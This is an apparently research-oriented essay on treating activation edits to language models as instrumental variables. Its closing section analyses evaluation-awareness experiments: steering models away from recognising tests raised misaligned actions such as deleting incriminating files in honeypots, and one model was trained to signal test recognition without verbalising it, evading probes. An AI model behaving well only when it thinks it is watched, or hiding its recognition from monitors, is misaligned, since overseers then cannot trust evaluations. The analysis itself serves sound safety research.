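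In their applications, the probit estimates are often more robust than the linear ones. In a study of how a third child affects mothers' employment, a direct effect of 0.7 percentage points reverses the sign of the linear estimate, while it takes 1.7 to 1.9 points to reverse the probit estimates designed for a yes-or-no treatment. But the extra robustness depends on assumptions about the hidden score. When they added a second instrument, one of those probit estimates moved from −0.211 to −0.126. The developer with a coin toss and a yes-or-no probe reading doesn't need these assumptions to interpret her ratio, so she can keep the linear formula. A probit model is more attractive if she uses a continuous harmfulness score and refusals are rare.

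### How strong would a side effect have to be?

Economists have had several of these methods for years but seldom use them. Cinelli and Hazlett report that only one of 27 papers using instrumental variables in the 2020 *American Economic Review* included a formal sensitivity analysis for unobserved variables. They think one reason is that a single γ is hard to judge when it combines biases from several side effects of the instrument and from possible confounding between the instrument and the outcome. The developer's coin toss rules out confounding, but her γ may still combine the effects of a push towards stock refusal phrases, a shift in a neighbouring concept and a general loss of competence.

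Cinelli and Hazlett describe side effects by how much variation they explain. Let r_Z be the share of the variation in the instrument that an omitted variable explains, and r_Y the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains once the instrument is taken into account. Leaving the variable out changes the reduced form by

√(r_Y × r_Z/(1 − r_Z)) × sd(Y)/sd(Z)

where sd(Y) is the standard deviation of the outcome after removing the instrument's effect. The robustness value is the strength that r_Y and r_Z must both reach to overturn the conclusion.

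In the running example, sd(Y) is 0.474 and sd(Z) is 0.50. Removing the whole reduced form of 0.30 requires r_Y and r_Z of about 0.27, so the robustness value is 27%. Because correlation is symmetric, r_Z is also the share of the side effect's variation that steering accounts for. Steering would have to account for about 27% of the variation in some other variable, such as readiness to decline, and that variable would have to account for about 27% of the remaining variation in refusal. Steering accounts for only about 25% of the variation in the harmfulness reading. A single side effect could therefore account for the whole result only if it responded to steering about as strongly as the intended concept does, or if it were even more closely linked to refusal.

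Cinelli and Hazlett also define an extreme robustness value, which allows the side effect to explain all the remaining variation in the outcome. That value is 9% here. A vector that overlaps heavily with the refusal direction might well exceed it, since readiness to decline should predict refusals closely.

Robustness values can be much lower. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024), which analyses whether inventors continued inventing, reports values between 2.25% and 2.95%. Yen's *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) extends the approach to effects among compliers. In data from an American job-training experiment, Yen finds that the first stage is robust to omitted variables but the reduced form and the treatment effect are more sensitive. A steering experiment could easily show the same pattern, so a large first stage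 shouldn't reassure the developer about exclusion.

The developer can also compare the robustness value with the side effects she has measured. If the strongest explains 5% of the variation on both sides, an unmeasured one would have to be about five times as strong to reach the robustness value. But the comparison is informative only if she has measured the side effects that matter. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes using such knowledge meaningfully in sensitivity analysis as an open challenge.

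### Estimating γ where the treatment cannot respond

None of these methods gives a value for γ. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld estimate it from a group in which the instrument doesn't change the treatment. In that group π is zero, so the reduced form βπ + γ equals γ, and any effect of the instrument must be direct.

Their main example concerns Catholic high schools in the United States. Families choose these schools, so a simple comparison of graduation rates may reflect differences between families rather than the effect of the schools. Earlier researchers had considered using a Catholic background as an instrument. Joseph Altonji and colleagues tested it in 2005 on children who were in public schools in eighth grade, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. Catholic children in this group still did better on several measures, so Altonji and colleagues concluded that researchers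 shouldn't use the instrument.

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld keep the instrument and correct for its direct effect. In the full sample, the instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of attending a Catholic high school on the probability of graduating is 0.251. Among the public-school children, a Catholic background raises that probability by 0.036, almost the whole full-sample reduced form, which Taylor and Wulff give as 0.037. After the correction, the estimated effect of attending a Catholic high school falls to 0.012, with a standard error of about 0.045. The estimate for college attendance falls from 0.408 to 0.059. The data no longer provide evidence that the schools made a difference, although effects of several percentage points remain possible.

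The correction depends on the direct effect being the same in both groups. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld acknowledge that it's unusual to assume this while also assuming that the instrument's effect on the treatment differs between the groups. They consider it most plausible when the first stage is zero by construction rather than by choice. For example, researchers use genetic variants that raise the risk of prostate cancer to study how the disease affects health. Women can't get prostate cancer, so any effect of the variants on women's health is direct. Families who chose a public school, by contrast, may differ from other Catholic families in ways that also influence graduation.

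A direct effect measured in one dataset may not hold in another. Taylor and Wulff applied the estimate of 0.036 to a public extract from the same kind of survey, where the reduced form was only 0.027. The estimated effect of Catholic schooling became −0.052, which they attribute to overcorrection rather than to harm from the schools. So a developer should measure γ for the same model, vector, layer and strength as in the main experiment.

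An estimated direct effect near zero also doesn't show that an instrument is valid. The study of mothers' employment uses as its instrument whether the first two children are of the same sex, because parents are more likely to have a third child if they are. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld tested a related instrument, having two boys, on mothers in the Netherlands who were born in countries with a strong preference for sons. In this group, having two boys didn't detectably change the number of children. The estimated direct effect on employment was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 1.7. A direct effect of 0.7 points in the harmful direction would be enough to reverse the sign of the American estimate, so the Dutch estimate is too imprecise to rule out a serious problem.

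### Controls for an edited model

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's examples are about people, but their method requires only a condition in which the edit acts as usual but the concept doesn't change. A developer could look for such a condition in the prompts, in the direction of the edit or in the layers after it. Each choice captures a different part of the direct effect.

**Prompts on which the concept cannot move.** Some requests are so plainly harmless that steering at the chosen strength never changes the probe's reading. A question about today's weather is an example, and a model without internet access may decline it anyway. Suppose that, on 1,000 such prompts, steering raises the refusal rate from 0.22 to 0.30. The control shift is 0.08, and the corrected effect is

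(0.30 − 0.08) / 0.50 = 0.44

The shift includes every side effect that works the same way on these prompts as on the others, whether it acts through stock phrases, a neighbouring concept or a hidden pathway. It misses side effects that occur only with particular wording or when the concept changes.

These prompts aren't quite like women in the prostate-cancer example, because steering may strengthen the concept without changing the probe's yes-or-no reading, as in the paired test of exclusion. Part of the 0.08 would then be the concept's own effect, and subtracting the full 0.08 would make the corrected estimate too low. The developer should therefore choose prompts on which the probe's continuous score also hardly changes.

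**Random directions of equal norm.** Researchers widely use these controls, usually to show that a steering vector has more effect than a random vector of the same size. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from Chinese towards English, the share of Chinese characters fell from 0.890 to 0.001, while random vectors of equal norm lowered it only to 0.866. If the direct effect equalled the shift caused by the random vectors, γ would be −0.024, compared with a reduced form of −0.889, and correcting for it would change the estimated effect of the language concept by less than 3%.

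But a random direction captures only the part of the direct effect that comes from the size of the push, such as general damage to the text, and misses the side effects specific to the steering vector's direction. Srivastav notes that random vectors are nearly at right angles to the language axis. The same is true of any other concept direction chosen in advance, for the same reason. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 0.02. If a harmfulness vector has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the refusal direction, it pushes along that direction about 14 times as hard as a typical random vector of the same length. Random vectors also push towards refusal as often as away from it, so their average effect is even smaller.

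This fits the measurements by Ong and colleagues, in which steering vectors had far larger side effects than random directions did.

A random control can even give an estimate of the direct effect with the wrong sign. Suppose that random pushes garble some answers and so lower refusals by 0.03. The harmfulness vector garbles answers to the same extent, but it also raises refusals by 0.11 through its overlap with the refusal direction, so its true direct effect is 0.08. Suppose also that the concept's true effect is 0.44. A developer who used −0.03 as the direct effect would estimate the concept's effect at 0.66, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate of 0.60.

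**Downstream clamping.** The developer can also create the zero first stage herself by steering as usual, then resetting the harmfulness reading at a later layer to its value on the same prompt without steering. If refusals still rise, the increase has bypassed that reading. This control captures direct effects on the prompts from the main experiment, including side effects that depend on their wording. It differs from the clamping in the Hidden-Pathway Contribution, which removes unusual activity but leaves side effects that stay within normal ranges.

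Clamping can overstate the direct effect if the model has a second copy of the concept that the reset doesn't change. The second copy still causes refusals, which the developer counts as a side effect. The reset is also an edit and may have side effects of its own. The developer can check for these by applying a reset of the same size in a random direction, although this check has the weakness just described.

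The clamped run also measures the direct effect while the concept stays at its unsteered value. Subtracting this direct effect from the reduced form leaves the concept's effect with steering on. If steering makes the model more responsive to harmfulness, the concept's effect will be smaller in ordinary use. To check this, the developer could leave steering off and set the reading to its value from the steered run. That would be a patching experiment on the concept itself and would need its own exclusion restriction.

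### When the direct effect differs between conditions

The estimate of 0.44 assumes that steering's direct effect is 0.08 on the main prompts as well as on the control prompts. This is doubtful if the model refuses the two sets at different rates without steering. Suppose a side effect adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusing, enough to raise a refusal rate from 0.30 to 0.38. On control prompts that the model refuses only 5% of the time, the same addition would raise the rate to 7%. The developer would then measure a direct effect of 0.02 instead of 0.08 and report a concept effect of 0.56. Control prompts that are plainly dangerous requests cause the same problem, because the model already refuses nearly all of them and the rate can rise only slightly. The developer should match the control prompts to the main prompts on refusal rate without steering, and also on length and format.

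She can test the assumption by dividing the control prompts into groups that differ in topic or wording. If the shift is 0.03 in one group and 0.13 in another, she has no good reason to expect exactly 0.08 on the main prompts. Similar shifts across the groups would support the assumption but wouldn't prove it, because the concept can move on the main prompts but not on the control prompts.

A planted pathway with a switch, like those Liu and Chen built, would give a more direct test. The developer could plant one that raises refusals on the main prompts by a known amount, then check whether the control shift rises by the same amount. If the pathway raises refusals by 0.12 on the main prompts but adds only 0.04 to the control shift, the control misses two thirds of that kind of side effect. Natural side effects may behave differently from the planted one, so this tests the control but doesn't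 measure the remaining error.

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld suggest allowing for a difference by giving γ a standard deviation of

0.125 × √(S₀² + S₁²)

where S₀ and S₁ are the standard errors of the instrument's estimated effect in the control group and in the rest of the sample. They adapt this from a rule of thumb for comparing groups in a regression. For high-school graduation, it gives 0.0018 and raises the standard error of the corrected estimate only from 0.045 to 0.046. That is too little. The direct effect of 0.036 has a standard error of 0.008 from sampling alone, over four times what the rule allows. The allowance also shrinks as the sample grows, although a real difference between the groups wouldn't. With thousands of prompts, the developer would be assuming that the direct effect is practically identical in both conditions.

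She can instead treat the two sources of uncertainty separately. With 1,000 independent control runs in each condition, the shift of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.02. Combining this with the sampling error of the main experiment gives a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.53 for the concept's effect. If the direct effect on the main prompts may also differ from the control shift by up to D, each end of the interval moves outwards by D/π. A D of 0.05 widens the interval by 0.10 on each side, giving 0.25 to 0.63. The interval would include zero if D reached about 0.17.

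It may be easier to defend a limit on the ratio of the direct effect to the control shift than a limit on their difference. If the direct effect on the main prompts is between half and twice the control shift, γ lies between 0.04 and 0.16, and the concept's effect is between 0.28 and 0.52 before sampling error. The estimate would fall to zero if steering's direct effect were 3.75 times as large on the main prompts as on the control prompts.

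Running several controls shows the plausible range better than running only one. Suppose the control prompts give a γ of 0.08, random directions give 0.02 and clamping gives 0.11, so the corrected effects are 0.44, 0.56 and 0.38. The developer shouldn't average these estimates, because the controls measure different things. Random directions probably miss most of the side effects specific to the steering vector, while clamping may count part of the concept's own effect as direct. Many steering studies report only the random control, which gives 0.56 here. If the side effects it misses also raise refusals, that estimate is best read as an upper limit on the concept's effect.

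## Combining several interventions that may each be invalid

In the linear model, data from a single edit can't contradict exclusion, because some value of γ always fits. A second edit aimed at the same concept allows a check. The developer might build another steering vector from different prompts, steer at another layer, patch in activations from other inputs, or erase the concept. If both edits are valid and the concept has the same effect in every run, the two ratios must be equal apart from sampling error. Economists call this comparison a test of overidentifying restrictions.

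Masten and Poirier (2021), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, write the condition for any two instruments without dividing:

reduced form of A × first stage of B = reduced form of B × first stage of A

They also show that each ratio should be computed with the other instruments as controls, because leaving out an invalid instrument can bias the ratios for the others. If the developer randomly gives each run one edit or none, she can do this by comparing the runs with each edit to the unedited runs rather than to all other runs.

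No published study seems to have run such a test on edits to a language model, so the numerical examples with edits are again invented.

### Why valid edits can disagree

Unequal ratios don't prove that an edit has a direct effect. Masten and Poirier note that the ratios can also differ if the treatment's effect varies from case to case or is nonlinear, or if an instrument is related to other influences on the outcome. Random assignment rules out only the last explanation.

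When the developer combines steering with erasure, the effects may well vary, because the two edits change how different prompts are read. In the refusal experiment, the ratio for steering is 0.60. Suppose erasure makes the 20% of runs that read as harmful without any edit read as harmless, and their refusal rate falls from 80% to 60%. The first stage is then −0.20 and the reduced form is −0.04, so the ratio for erasure is 0.20. The two ratios differ even though both edits are valid.

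The developer can investigate this by running every prompt under every edit. She can then compare the change in refusals on only the prompts that two edits both switch in the same direction. If the two edits still change refusals by different amounts, differences between prompts can't be the reason, but the edits may have moved different components of "harmfulness", as in the cholesterol example.

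Probe errors can also cause disagreement or hide it. If the probe makes more mistakes under one edit than another, valid edits will give different ratios. If it makes the same mistakes under all of them, the ratios will agree but will all be too large.

### Many imperfect instruments

Geneticists have the most experience with this problem: they often have dozens or hundreds of genetic variants for one trait, and they expect pleiotropy to make some of them invalid. Zhao (2021), in *Leverage Mendelian Randomization to Learn Meaningful Representations*, gives the example of variants in the HMGCR gene, which researchers use to study whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. The gene is also associated with body weight, which may affect heart disease by another route.

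Suppose the developer has five edits for harmfulness, with first stages from 0.2 to 0.6, and the concept's true effect on refusal is 0.30. The table shows two possibilities for the edits' side effects. If they are fixed, every edit directly raises refusals by 0.10. If they are proportional, each edit's direct effect is 0.30 times its first stage.

| First stage | Reduced form, fixed side effects | Ratio | Reduced form, proportional side effects | Ratio |
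|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The spread in the ratios, from 0.47 to 0.80, reveals the fixed side effects. With 2,000 runs per edit and about as much noise as in the refusal experiment, the weakest edit's ratio would have a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the developer would notice the spread. With 100 runs per edit, the standard error would be about 0.3, and she could easily miss the spread.

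The test cannot detect the proportional side effects. All five edits give 0.60, twice the true effect, and more runs would only make them agree more closely. Masten and Poirier (2020), in an earlier version of *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, stress that the test checks only whether the instruments are consistent with each other, which they can be when they all share the same bias.

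When the ratios disagree, the developer needs a further assumption to get an estimate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, explain why. Five edits give five equations of the form

reduced form = β × first stage + γ

with six unknowns, namely β and five direct effects.

### If most edits are valid

One solution is to assume that more than half of the edits that move the concept have no direct effect. More than half of the ratios then equal β, so the median does too. If only the two weakest edits in the example had a direct effect of 0.10, the ratios would be 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.63 and 0.80. Their median would be 0.30 and their average 0.47. But when every edit has a direct effect, as in the table, the median is 0.55 if those effects are fixed and 0.60 if they are proportional.

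A simple median gives a noisy ratio as much influence as a precise one, so Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016) propose a weighted median in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*. The weighted median tolerates invalid instruments as long as they supply less than half of the information. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* calls this condition subtly different from the simple median's assumption and doesn't consider either more plausible in general.

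The choice between the simple and weighted median could matter a lot for edits. With equal numbers of runs, the weight of a ratio is roughly proportional to the square of its first stage, so the two strongest of the five edits have 68% of the weight. If those two have a direct effect of 0.10 and the other three are valid, the simple median is 0.30 but the weighted median is 0.47. Strong edits often have the most side effects, so the simple median is probably safer here.

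A weaker version of the assumption requires only that the valid instruments form the largest group with the same ratio. Two valid edits would be enough if the three invalid ones all gave different ratios. If the three invalid ones all gave the same wrong ratio, this rule would return it.

### If side effects are unrelated to strength

*Identification and Inference with Many Invalid Instruments* (Kolesár, Chetty and colleagues, 2011) allows every instrument to affect the outcome directly, as long as these direct effects are uncorrelated with the instruments' effects on the treatment. One of its examples is research on how prison affects people's later lives. Courts randomly assign defendants to judges, some of whom imprison more people than others. A judge may also affect a defendant in other ways, but the method still works if those effects are unrelated to how often the judge chooses prison,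 because they then average out across many judges.

Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, use nearly the same assumption, which they call InSIDE (instrument strength independent of direct effect). Their method, Egger regression, plots each instrument's reduced form against its first stage and fits a line that need not pass through the origin:

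reduced form = intercept + slope × first stage

Under InSIDE, the intercept estimates the average direct effect and the slope estimates β. For the fixed side effects in the table, the line has an intercept of 0.10 and a slope of exactly 0.30, the true effect. A line forced through the origin would have a slope of 0.52. The intercept is the predicted change in refusals for an edit that doesn't move the concept, so it plays the same role as the shift on control prompts in the single-instrument analysis.

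In general, the slope is

β + covariance(γ, π) / variance(π)

With proportional side effects, the second term is 0.30, so the slope is 0.60 and the intercept is zero. The developer would wrongly conclude that her edits have no direct effect. The method can also fail when the side effects are only partly proportional. If the direct effects were 0.02 + 0.20π, they would still average 0.10, but the line would have a slope of 0.50 and an intercept of only 0.02.

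Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess warn that InSIDE fails when instruments act through something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. A language model might represent "dangerous topic" separately from "harmful request", with the "dangerous topic" representation influencing both the harmfulness reading and refusal. An edit that strengthens that representation more would then have both a larger first stage and a larger direct effect.

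Even when InSIDE holds, Egger regression is imprecise. The same paper re-examines whether blood pressure causes coronary artery disease, using 29 variants. The standard method estimates that each unit of systolic pressure raises the log-odds of disease by 0.054, which is highly significant. Egger regression estimates 0.015, which is not distinguishable from zero, but its wide interval is consistent with randomised trials showing that lowering blood pressure helps. In the paper's simulations with 25 valid instruments and the largest sample, the standard method detected a true effect 98% of the time and Egger regression only 35%, so a developer with five edits should expect a very uncertain slope.

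She should also measure the first stages and the refusals on different prompts. Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, advises against the method when both measurements come from the same subjects. He also accepts that the method can be more biased than the standard estimate if InSIDE fails, and he finds a major flaw in a test that others had proposed for detecting such failures.

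Kolesár and colleagues describe another design that the developer could use with a single edit. They start from one basic instrument, quarter of birth, and let its effect on schooling differ by state and year of birth, which gives 500 instruments. They then control for quarter of birth itself, so a direct effect that is the same for everyone doesn't bias the estimate. They find little evidence of direct effects in the data they analyse. The developer could apply one vector to many groups of prompts and check whether refusals rise more in the groups where the concept moves more. This removes a side effect that is equal across groups. It doesn't help if the vector also has larger side effects on the prompts that respond strongly to it.

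### If the model is wrong by no more than necessary

Masten and Poirier allow every instrument a direct effect instead of choosing which instruments to trust. They look for combinations of limits on these effects that fit the data but would contradict it if any one limit were tightened. Their "falsification adaptive set" contains every value of β that fits at least one of these combinations. In the linear model with one treatment, the set runs from the smallest ratio to the largest, so it is a single number if all the ratios are equal. The researcher doesn't have to choose a value for γ.

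Masten and Poirier's main example is a study by Duranton, Morrow and Turner of whether highways increase the weight of goods that American cities export. Duranton and colleagues used railway routes from 1898, historical exploration routes and a 1947 highway plan as instruments. They chose instruments "for which threats to validity differ", so that agreement between them would be informative. In the main specification, the standard estimate is 0.39. After excluding the railway instrument as too weak, Masten and Poirier find a set from 0.18 to 0.42. With all the additional controls, the set runs from 0.18 to 0.69. The effect remains positive, but its size is much less certain than the original study suggested.

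For the five edits with fixed side effects, the set runs from 0.47 to 0.80 and misses the true value of 0.30. The true value requires a direct effect of 0.10 for every edit. An effect of 0.47 requires smaller direct effects of about 0.02, 0.03, 0, 0.05 and 0.07, in the order of the table, so the method excludes the direct effects of 0.10. This exclusion is justified only if the violations are no larger than needed to explain the disagreement among the edits, and nothing about steering makes that likely.

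Apfel and Windmeijer (2024) state the condition explicitly in *The Falsification Adaptive Set in Linear Models with Instrumental Variables*. If the only problem is direct effects, the set runs from β plus the smallest value of γ/π to β plus the largest. It therefore contains β if at least one edit that moves the concept is valid, or if the errors of different edits have opposite signs. With proportional side effects, the set is the single point 0.60, so the estimate looks certain.

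### Do activation edits fail together?

All three strategies give the wrong answer when side effects are proportional, so it matters how closely real edits resemble that case. Steering with one vector at five strengths matches it whenever the side effects grow in proportion to the strength, and the five interventions then amount to one instrument measured five times.

Different vectors can have the same problem. Zhao considers variants that all act on one biological pathway, which changes the treatment by θ and directly changes the outcome by α. Every variant then has the ratio β + α/θ, however strongly it acts on the pathway. If the shared pathway raises harmfulness by 0.50 and directly raises refusals by 0.15, the ratio is 0.30 + 0.15/0.50 = 0.60 for every edit that uses it. Steering vectors could easily share a pathway because researchers often build them by contrasting harmful with harmless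 prompts. The model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones, so the difference contains both harmfulness and readiness to refuse. A vector built from new prompts of the same kind would contain much the same mixture.

Even if the vectors point in different directions, agreement between their estimates may not be reassuring. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* shows that, for weak steering, infinitely many different vectors are approximately equivalent. In this approximation, a matrix J describes how the model's output scores respond to a change in the activation. Adding a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v doesn't alter its effect on the output, as in Grant and colleagues' null-space argument. An edit with v₀ added would look like a new instrument but have the same reduced form. If adding v₀ didn't change the probe's reading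 either, the new edit's ratio would be guaranteed to agree with the original.

The algebra is sound for one prompt, but the proof treats the ignored directions as the same for all prompts, even though J differs between them. The paper also identifies these directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, rather than from J. That variation shows where activations usually lie, but not which directions the model ignores.

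The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding random vectors at right angles to v changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which the paper counts as negligible. It doesn't report what percentage of the steering effect remained. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar trait scores, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because two vectors that have little effect on the trait would also produce them.

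The next-token scores changed a good deal more. Adding a vector as long as v to v moved them 54% to 105% as far as steering itself had. The paper emphasises that replacing v with a random vector moved them further. But a random vector of equal length lies about 1.4 times as far from v as the perturbed vector does, so distance alone predicts that the perturbation would change the scores about 0.71 times as much as the random replacement. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. So the perturbed vectors weren't equivalent in everything they did, though they may have been on the trait that the researchers measured.

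Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide more direct evidence that different vectors act through the same parts of the model. They built refusal vectors in three ways: by subtracting average activations, by training on text that expresses the desired behaviour, and by training on pairs of contrasting responses. For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between model components that carries the steering effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to retain at least 85% of the effect, their threshold for an adequate circuit, when every other connection kept its unsteered value.

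In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for the three methods overlapped by roughly 90% or more, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice as large carried less than 10%. Yet the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the methods agreed on some of the important entries.

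If the shared circuit includes a route to refusal that bypasses harmfulness, all three vectors can use it, so their agreement is weak evidence for exclusion. Sharing a circuit also doesn't prove that their side effects are proportional, because two vectors may use the same connections in different proportions. A circuit that carries 85% of the effect may omit a side effect specific to one vector. Cheng and colleagues compared vectors applied at the same layer, and edits at different layers may have less in common.

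Some side effects are probably closer to the fixed case. For example, five vectors of equal length may damage the text about equally, however much each one moves the concept. Egger regression would remove the bias from this damage but not the bias from a shared pathway. The shared pathway seems the greater danger for vectors built from similar prompts at the same layer, so the developer should treat their agreement as weak evidence.

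### Edits with different weaknesses

The check is more informative if the developer chooses edits that would fail for different reasons, as Duranton and colleagues tried to do with their routes and maps. The developer could start by changing the prompts, building one vector from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses equally often. This should remove much of the readiness to decline. Another edit could patch in activations from closely matched prompts, where hidden pathways are less of a concern but small differences in wording may matter. A third could act at a different layer. If a steering vector's ratio is too large because of a refusal component, there is no particular reason to expect the other two ratios to be wrong by the same amount.

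Pushing the concept in opposite directions gives estimates on either side of the true effect if the side effect has the same sign both times. Suppose steering raises harmfulness by 0.50, erasure lowers it by 0.20, and both garble enough text to reduce refusals by 0.05. If β is 0.30, refusals change by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 under steering and by −0.06 − 0.05 = −0.11 under erasure. Dividing by the changes in harmfulness gives 0.20 and 0.55, on either side of β. But if the side effect reverses along with the push, as a refusal component in the vector would, both ratios are wrong in the same direction.

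If the developer then uses Egger regression, she has to be careful about how she codes the edits. Geneticists usually code every instrument so that its first stage is positive, and Lin, Pan and Pan (2022), in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization*, point out that the result depends on this coding. In the example, a line through the original points (0.50, 0.10) and (−0.20, −0.11) has the correct slope of 0.30. Recoding erasure as (0.20, 0.11) also reverses the sign of its side effect, and the slope becomes −0.03. A side effect that always lowers refusals is the same for both edits only in the original coding.

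She can also test whether her set of edits would detect a violation by planting a hidden pathway like Liu and Chen's and recomputing the ratios. If the ratios move apart, the comparison can detect that kind of side effect. If they all rise together, their earlier agreement was no evidence that such a side effect was absent.

Until she has such evidence, it makes sense to count families of edits instead of individual edits. Suppose four steering vectors built from similar prompts give ratios near 0.60 and one patching experiment gives 0.35. The median is about 0.60, but only because the steering family has four members. Reporting 0.60 for steering and 0.35 for patching would be more accurate. Adding four more vectors from the same prompts wouldn't make the 0.60 estimate more believable.

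## What the analysis would say about claims that bear on alignment

How much a developer must know about an edit's side effects depends on what she wants to conclude. Researchers have edited activations to test three claims that matter for alignment: that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, that it refuses requests because it recognises harm, and that a protected attribute such as gender drives its decisions. No published study seems to have analysed these edits as instruments, so the tipping values must be calculated from the published figures.

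### What each conclusion has to rule out

To conclude that a mechanism exists, a developer needs a lower bound on the effect that stays above zero. To conclude that a behaviour does not depend on a concept, she needs an upper bound below the level she can tolerate. One experiment can easily provide the first bound without the second.

In an invented example, a model recognises a test in every run and takes no harmful actions. Its developer worries that it behaves well only because it recognises the test. She steers it away from that recognition on 100 prompts and again sees no harmful actions, but the 95% interval for the rate of harmful actions under steering extends to 3.6%. If steering removes the recognition in 40% of runs and has no direct effect on harmful actions, recognition could be preventing harmful actions in up to 0.036/0.40 = 9% of the runs where steering removes it. If steering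 might also directly reduce the rate of harmful actions by up to 2 percentage points, that limit rises to (0.036 + 0.02)/0.40 = 14%.

The other 60% of runs are a bigger problem. The model still recognises the test in them, so they don't show what it would do if it didn't. In the worst case it would act harmfully in all of them, which puts the upper bound on the average effect at about 64%.

A conclusion of absence therefore needs a nearly complete first stage. Side effects that cause harmful actions can only make the upper bound too high, so this conclusion is safe from them. But they would produce the same increase in harmful actions as removing a recognition that prevents them, which undermines the conclusion that recognition has that effect.

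### Does the model behave well because it recognises a test?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 100 honeypots, made-up scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files before a compliance scan. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of cases that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then pushed the model's activations away from 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as undergoing testing and one describing it as talking to a user. Every vector made the model mention tests less often, and some raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most.

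Here the instrument is the push, the concept is recognition of a test, and the behaviour is a misaligned action. The largest reduced form is 0.08 to 0.09. Because the first stage can't exceed 1, exclusion would imply that recognition prevents misaligned actions in at least 8–9% of the runs where the push removes it. The tipping value is therefore a direct effect of 8–9 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, a smaller direct effect would leave the sign uncertain, because the 95% interval for 8 cases in 100 starts at about 3.5%.

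Anthropic also steered the model away from ten random autoencoder features, and none produced a misaligned action. This is decent evidence that general damage doesn't explain the results for the other features, which had the same length as the random ones. The prompt-pair vectors had different lengths, so they lack a matched control.

The most likely direct effect is a loss of general wariness. A model that finds a situation suspicious may both suspect a test and think harder about whether an action is wrong, and thinking harder would also protect real users. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" could weaken both responses. Anthropic thinks its vectors are less likely to combine awareness with alignment because the prompts and features don't refer to good or bad behaviour, but the vectors could reduce wariness without any such reference. Less wariness would lead to more misaligned actions,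 so 8–9% is best read as an upper limit on the part of the increase caused by reduced recognition of tests.

In 1,000 unsteered samples from an earlier version of the model, four of the features weakly predicted which responses would be aligned, even among responses that never mentioned a test. Confounding could explain this result, but side effects of an edit could not, so it adds modest support for some effect of recognition.

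The honeypot experiment doesn't measure the first stage, which is the effect of steering on whether the model recognizes a test. It counts how often the model mentions a test, but mentions and recognition can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on two later models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Steering might likewise stop the model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognizing one.

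Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to tell from the activations which answers would contain the sign, using ten linear probes, 22 readouts of the words an activation promotes, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of these methods worked reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) adds that prompt format can confound probes for this concept.

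Recognition also varied between tests. When the model was told in its system prompt that it belonged to the family that uses the sign, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions but in only 5.0% of responses to the harmful requests in HarmBench. If a model rarely recognises a test, steering can't reduce its recognition much. A developer could steer this model and use the sign to measure her first stage, although the training may have changed how the model represents tests.

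For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built its control vectors in the same way as its awareness vectors, but from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In automated audits, suppressing one awareness vector moderately raised misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, while the controls had much smaller effects. This is better evidence that the construction method didn't cause the increase, but wariness remains a possible explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which would then help in deployment too.

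In three agentic scenarios, including one that tempts the model to blackmail someone, misaligned actions stayed near zero under steering. Anthropic used an activation oracle to estimate how often the model recognised the blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. Steering reduced this rate substantially, but it remained fairly high. So the first stage was incomplete even if the oracle is accurate, which Donnelly and colleagues' results make doubtful. The near-zero rate of misaligned actions is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave as well if it did not recognise the test.

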